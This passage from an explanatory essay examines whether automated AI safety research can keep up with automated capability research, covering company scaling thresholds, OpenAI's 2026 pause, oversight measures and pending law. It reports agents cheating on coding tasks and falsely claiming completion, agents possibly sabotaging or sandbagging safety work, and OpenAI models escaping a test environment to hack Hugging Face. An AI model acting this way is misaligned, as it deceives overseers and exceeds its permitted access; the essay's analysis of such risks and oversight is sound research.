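| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether punishing bad reasoning removes cheating or only hides it |
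| Conceptual research | People think and argue about it | Deciding whether varied evidence adds up to a safety case |

Anthropic's two experiments belong in the top row. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about normal science too, because people have judged it well in the past. Safety researchers can also run experiments on AI models at computer speed, often with less compute than capability research needs. He worries most about conceptual research, because philosophers and futurists can argue about a question for decades without settling it, and an AI trained on their approval might learn to be persuasive instead of correct.

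Mistakes can also do more harm in safety research than in capabilities research. A company that loses a training run to a flawed idea can pay for another, but one that releases a dangerous model because of a flawed safety case may not be able to correct the mistake.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that agents could produce a convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessment without intending to deceive. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that nobody would think to look for, such as giving a file a name that reveals to a model that it is being tested. They can also be bad at admitting failure. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5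 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. Some alignment problems may be impossible to solve in the time available, and a company would need its agents to say so.

Even correct papers can together lead to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model has no hidden aims, but all depend on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose the company initially puts the chance of hidden aims at 10%, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.01%. But if there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and all ten papers are therefore worthless, the chance is still about 1%, roughly a hundred times higher. A company with thousands of AI-written papers would find it very hard to work out which of them share such assumptions.

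Human researchers make such mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether" until later experiments and a new theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues accept that all research contains errors, but argue that scientists usually correct them by trying things out. Nobody can safely test a theory this way if it means releasing a possibly dangerous AI system.

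Slow tests could also hold back automated safety research. The August agents could try about 150 methods per problem because each took half an hour to train. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability. If each attempt needed a three-day test, five agents would take 90 days to make 150 attempts. Extra agents could run more tests at once, but much of the August progress came from building on earlier results.

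The best counterargument is that capability researchers face many of these problems too. They need agents that do good work even when nobody can score it, so companies have a strong commercial reason to find solutions. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this, but worries that companies may first automate the capability research they can score, and learn to judge the rest only when little time is left.

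I think the results so far justify this concern, because agents have done best on tasks that already had a score. The work that agents can't speed up would then limit the overall pace.

### Trusting the research that would establish trust

A company needs some reason to trust an agent before relying on its safety research, but the purpose of that research is to determine whether the company can trust its agents. The problem is worst if the agent has flawed aims, since it would then be studying itself or a similar successor. It could slip errors into the work or deliberately underperform.

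The problem also repeats with every generation. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, people establish that the first agent has no hidden agenda. That agent then helps to vet the second, the second helps to vet the third, and so on. Clark calculates that an alignment method that is 99.9% accurate in each generation would be about 95% accurate after 50 generations and about 61% accurate after 500, assuming nobody corrects errors along the way.

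One option is to start with work that people can check without trusting the agent that did it, as a mathematician can check a stranger's proof. Carlsmith suggests first using agents for experiments whose results people can test, then using those results to build better tools for judging conceptual work. He thinks this could work in principle even with an agent that has bad aims, though he calls the prospect scary. In the August study, each agent had to describe its method before seeing any results, and another model compared the description with the code. This makes it harder for an agent to invent an explanation afterwards. But checking an agent's work can't reveal a good idea that the agent withheld.

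Companies could also use weaker models that they have more reason to trust. A model that can't plan elaborate deception is a safer assistant, and Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 suggests a weaker model could still be useful. But those two models were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A much weaker model would be easier to trust but might not understand what it was checking. Carlsmith compares this to asking a large team of untrained online workers to judge new research in string theory. Splitting the question into small parts, or having AI systems debate it for them, might not help enough.

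Researchers can measure how much such methods help. Carlsmith proposes giving physicists who don't know string theory an AI assistant that has never seen certain recent results, and checking whether they can reach the right answers together. Bowkis and colleagues suggest similar tests on finished research projects. These tests would show how well the methods work on questions with known answers, but a company would still have to assume that they also work when nobody knows the answer.

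Another team, using another company's model, could try to replicate an important experiment from its description alone. This would protect against lucky results and against sabotage by a single model. It would be less useful against errors that both models make, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues also propose a more demanding exercise, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a body of research and a second team tries to find them with AI help. This would at least let the company measure how often errors are missed.

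These methods can break the circle for much of the work, because a company needs very little trust to use a result it can check itself. Whether they can break it for the final judgement about a model depends on how much conceptual research that judgement requires. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can do enough of this research themselves to get a trustworthy AI researcher, which could then help with the rest. Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed, so agents trained on it would learn the same flaws. Carlsmith still thinks companies should try to automate the research, since people working without AI would probably be too slow if capability research had already sped up.

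### How much compute and staff go to safety?

Agents can speed up safety research only if companies use them for it. Small experiments are cheap. At the rate OpenAI's median researcher was spending on agents in August 2026, one researcher's spending over a year would pay for about eight experiments like the one in April. A company can also move agents from capabilities to safety much faster than it can retrain people. But experiments on the largest models could require a lot of compute that the company also wants for its next model. Carlsmith gives the example of testing whether different kinds of initial training produce hidden aims.

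The available figures cover only part of the compute used for safety. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its agents adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the models it monitors. That figure is not a share of the company's total compute, and it leaves out safety research. Monitoring can catch an agent misbehaving without showing how to train a better one. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment.

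Staff numbers are also hard to interpret. OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team in February 2026 and moved the members to other parts of the company, according to *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026). They may have continued to do safety work there, and safety researchers who work alongside the people training the models could have more influence than a separate team. But outsiders can no longer use the team's size to count them.

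Companies also have a lot of freedom in what they call safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made models better behaved and much better products, so a company could count all of that work as safety or none of it. A stricter definition would include only the work a company would drop if all it cared about was capability and sales. If companies published how much compute they used each year for that work and for the rest of their research, outsiders could see whether safety's share of the agents' work was growing or shrinking.

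## What could tie the pace of AI research to evidence of safety?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy that calls for more safeguards once AI automates or speeds up AI research past a certain threshold. These thresholds are the main existing link between the pace of research and evidence of safety, but the link is weak. In November 2026 Anthropic decided that it had met its threshold, and the safeguards it had planned for that point don't include slowing down. OpenAI slowed down for part of July and August because its agents had attacked another company and its next model looked dangerous at hacking, not because of a threshold for automated research.

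### What the companies' thresholds require

The table summarizes Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version). RAND, a research organisation, grades security from 1 to 5 by how capable a thief it would stop. Level 4 should stop most operations by the most capable states.

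| Threshold | What would count | What the company says should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, externally reviewed reports |
| OpenAI, High | As useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
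| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates | Security at about RAND level 3 |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at similar cost | Security at about RAND level 4 |

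Only OpenAI's Critical level comes with an instruction to halt. It is also much harder to reach than Anthropic's doubling threshold, since OpenAI could work at four times its 2024 pace without meeting the speed criterion. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement in November 2026 and released it, as its framework allows. The rating affects how well OpenAI has to guard the model but doesn't limit how soon it can build the next one.

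Google DeepMind does not quantify "substantially". It does set alert thresholds, which are test results meant to give warning before a model reaches the level. It also wants a safety case before large-scale internal use of such a model, which matters because a model can speed up research without being released.

Anthropic's doubling means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which multiplies a company's effective computing power by nine. A year at double the pace would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9). If compute still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in that year. Doubling researchers' productivity would fall far short of this, and the policy warns against confusing the two.

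### Anthropic decides it has met its threshold

The decision appeared in documents that Anthropic filed for its planned share sale. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of these documents. On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On November 2, it added that it had already noticed one late, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...".

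Four days earlier, Cotra had argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, citing METR's estimate that progress at the company had doubled. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, said with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects.

Counting expected progress is sensible because benchmark scores show how productive research was some months ago, so a company that waits for them will act late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. According to Zinner, the filing doesn't name the future models behind the decision or give a size or date for the expected acceleration. He also found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

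The choice of baseline could also change the answer. The policy compares progress with the fastest pace Anthropic sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had other causes. If that faster pace lasted long enough to count as the baseline, a doubling would be much further away than with the earlier, slower pace.

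Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central logs of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training data that conflicts with Claude's constitution. It also wants its staff to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its public bug-bounty programmes combined. Some of this work began early. Anthropic reported in April that it had launched its planned security projects.

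These measures should produce much better evidence than outsiders or even Anthropic had before, but the plan doesn't say what the company would do if the evidence were bad. The policy would call for Anthropic to report noteworthy findings, such as evidence in the logs that a model had tampered with its successor's training data, but it doesn't name any finding at this threshold that would oblige the company to stop.

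Under an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account published on the day of the change, adds that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. The old promise was therefore weaker than many people thought, but it did set a point at which Anthropic would have to stop or explain publicly why it hadn't.

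Anthropic still recommends a standard for the whole industry, based on what it thinks safety would require. At this threshold, a developer should be able to make a strong argument that neither insiders, including the chief executive, nor even spies backed by leading states could misuse or steal its models. It should also show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, while allowing for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated much of the evidence. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting this standard alone.

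### What outside reviewers thought of the evidence

Anthropic's risk reports are supposed to show whether automated research is dangerous yet, and METR has reviewed that section in two of the reports. The February 2026 report argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument. It found faults in the staff survey and objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of research accelerating greatly before it is fully automated.

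METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of what it had learned since Opus 4.6 came out, from its own tests of the model and from the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field. This was a reasonable way to judge one model, but it has a weakness as a way to control the pace of research, because the reassuring evidence came after the release. Faster progress leaves less time to gather such evidence before the next model comes out.

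In August, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but ai.rud.is noted that the company was less confident in that rating because models had nearly reached the maximum scores on the best tests. METR agreed that the risk from the models of July 15 was low. It also thought those models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold, although Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models hadn't.

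METR published this view on November 5, 113 days after the date it concerned. If the pace of progress had doubled, the models had by then improved as much as they previously would have in seven and a half months. METR did a lot of work in that time and the delay was no great failure, but a threshold meant as an early warning requires a faster assessment. Monthly figures that an outside group could check would help more than a longer report twice a year.

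### What happened when OpenAI slowed down

OpenAI's pause is the best test so far of whether a company will give up speed for safety. In July 2026 its models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported. Early evidence then suggested that its coming Astra model might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and its September figures show what stopped:

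- **July 20:** OpenAI shut down the service that ran code for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release.
- **Up to August 6:** Most of the computing power that Astra-class experiments used in this period went on testing the new safeguards.
- **August 7:** OpenAI allowed work on Astra only in more secure environments. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%.
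- **August 18:** The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, along with a significant number of other Astra jobs.

OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* describes the company's pacing as "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". The August restrictions hardly reduced training overall. OpenAI reports that other models' use of chips rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of Astra's decline. These percentages imply that the other models had already been using about three times as many chips as Astra, so total use in the training that OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2%.

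Moving the chips to other models did no harm if the restriction was meant to keep one dangerous model away from weak computer systems. But the restriction would have done little to give safety research time to catch up, because researchers could keep discovering better training methods with the other models and apply them to Astra later. OpenAI concludes that debates about the pace of AI should consider where restricted compute goes. A limit on pace would have to cover all research compute, or at least experiments on any model that could help build the next one.

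A change to OpenAI's rules also ties permission to evidence more directly than any of the thresholds do. If its monitoring system finds that a model has probably broken a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The default is therefore to stop when in doubt, whereas most company policies let work continue until someone shows that it is dangerous. The rule covers single runs and depends on a monitor noticing the problem, but a company could apply the same principle to larger decisions.

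The pause shows that a leading company can stop important work for weeks. OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" but still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. However, OpenAI itself decided when to stop, what to exempt and when to start again. It said it wanted more evidence of alignment before the largest run went ahead, without saying how much would be enough.

### Which measurements would help most

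Better thresholds would need regular measurements of oversight as well as of speed. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures of research automation. Several concern how fast AI is improving or how much companies spend. These four have the most to do with whether people are still in control:

| Measure | What it would show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Permission lists | Which actions AI systems may take with no human approval | Shows what a company allows, not what happens |
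| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | How far people rely on AI when they set research priorities, start training runs or release models | Relies on staff to describe their own decisions accurately |
| Subversion incidents | How often AI systems really try to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Better detection makes the count rise |
| Planted sabotage | What share of deliberate attempts the company's oversight catches | An AI told to misbehave may not act like one that does so unprompted |

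Chan and colleagues think permission lists and surveys about decisions are the easiest to start with. A company would only have to write down what it already permits and ask the people who made each large decision how they made it. The measures are more useful together. For example, if a company was lengthening its list of actions allowed without supervision while its monitors caught a smaller share of planted sabotage, that would be a good reason to stop lengthening the list.

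The planted-sabotage test could even set a speed limit. Suppose agents make N changes to a company's research systems each month, a share q of those changes is harmful, and oversight catches a share d of the harmful ones. Then

harmful changes missed = N × q × (1 − d)

A company could agree in advance to let its agents' output grow only as fast as its measured detection rate allowed. If oversight catches 90% of harmful changes and output doubles, it has to catch 95% to keep the number of missed changes the same. If output quadruples, it has to catch 97.5%. None of the thresholds above works like this. Since the detection rate would be measured only on planted attempts, a cautious company would leave some margin.

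Some of these figures would be useful to rivals or embarrassing to publish, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some confidentially, including those on high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents and how companies divide their compute. Confidential figures are less useful to independent researchers, but they would let a regulator compare companies, which nobody can do now. OpenAI wants the law to require companies, including itself, to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

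### Calls to slow down, and the objections

Some leaders of AI research are asking for a slower pace. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in a September essay that "this is a time that calls for extreme caution" and that he feared nobody was prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. He had signed a July open letter asking the US government to pace AI development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Sam Altman shared Pachocki's essay and called it important. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, have suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators.

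Anthropic says it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's share-offering documents that it will accept evaluators working inside the company even if other developers do not, but wants all other measures to apply across the industry.

The reason is competition. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This is a good argument against a long pause by one company, but a much weaker one against a short pause. A company three months ahead of its rivals can stop for two months and still be ahead, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost its place by pausing for two weeks. Every company can also use the same argument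 as an excuse, so it supports an agreement or a law better than it supports carrying on.

Financial pressure makes the excuse more tempting. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. It has also committed to roughly $800 billion of compute. Such a company may sincerely want an agreement to slow down, but the agreement would cost it a lot of money, and investors could reasonably ask its managers not to rush into one.

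Cheating is a harder problem, and if only honest companies obeyed a treaty, the others could take the lead. Large data centres are difficult to hide, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether their chips are serving customers, training a new model or running experiments. OpenAI's August figures show how easily compute moves between uses even when nobody is trying to deceive anyone. An agreement would therefore need inspectors who could see what the chips were doing. Companies have so far been reluctant to show this, and Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of how it divides its compute. Inspectors would also need access to companies in other countries, including China, whose governments might treat the same information as a state secret.

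A slowdown would also delay the benefits. If automated research led to a cure for a disease, each month's delay would mean another month of deaths that the cure could have prevented. Better cyber defences might come too late to stop an attack by someone who had ignored the agreement. How much would be lost depends on what slows down. A limit on how quickly AI companies automate their own research needn't stop hospitals, drug companies or security teams from using existing models. Defence is the hardest case, because defenders may need a better model than the attackers have, and an agreement might have to exempt some defensive work.

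### What the law requires in December 2026

No American law yet ties the pace of AI research to evidence of safety. The most relevant law in force is California's SB 53, passed in 2025. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which must explain how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk of a model getting around oversight. Developers must also send summaries of those assessments to the state, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them.

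SB 53 gives companies' promises some legal force, since California can fine a company that breaks its own framework. But each company writes its framework and can change it if it publishes its reasons. Anthropic handles the law's requirements in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the state may not be able to enforce the policy's threshold for automated research. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to require companies to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and testing. This requirement would have applied to the agents in the Medicare and Hugging Face cases.

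The federal measures are all proposals. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, though the FRONTIER Act would not set binding safety standards. None would override stricter state laws.

| Measure | Status | What it would do about pace |
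|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law | Requires companies to assess and report risks from internal use, but sets no limit on pace |
| OpenAI's proposed changes to SB 53 | Proposed | Would require monitoring during training |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Federal bill | Would create evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Federal bill | Would require approval before a company releases an advanced model |
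| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Manchester Compact | British proposal for an international agreement | Would seek human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks |

Approval before release would come too late for automated research, because a company could use an unreleased model for months to build its successor and ask for approval only when it wanted to sell one of them. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to tying pace to evidence, because evaluators inside the company could see such a model at work and the government could then order a limit. However, most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it this month, they would begin in about June 2028, three months after OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher.

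Britain wants to begin with an international agreement. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, November 2026). He plans to seek an agreement called the Manchester Compact while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and has indicated that a British AI law should wait until countries have agreed on principles. Such an agreement could answer the objection about rivals, but only if it included China and the United States and gave someone the right to inspect.
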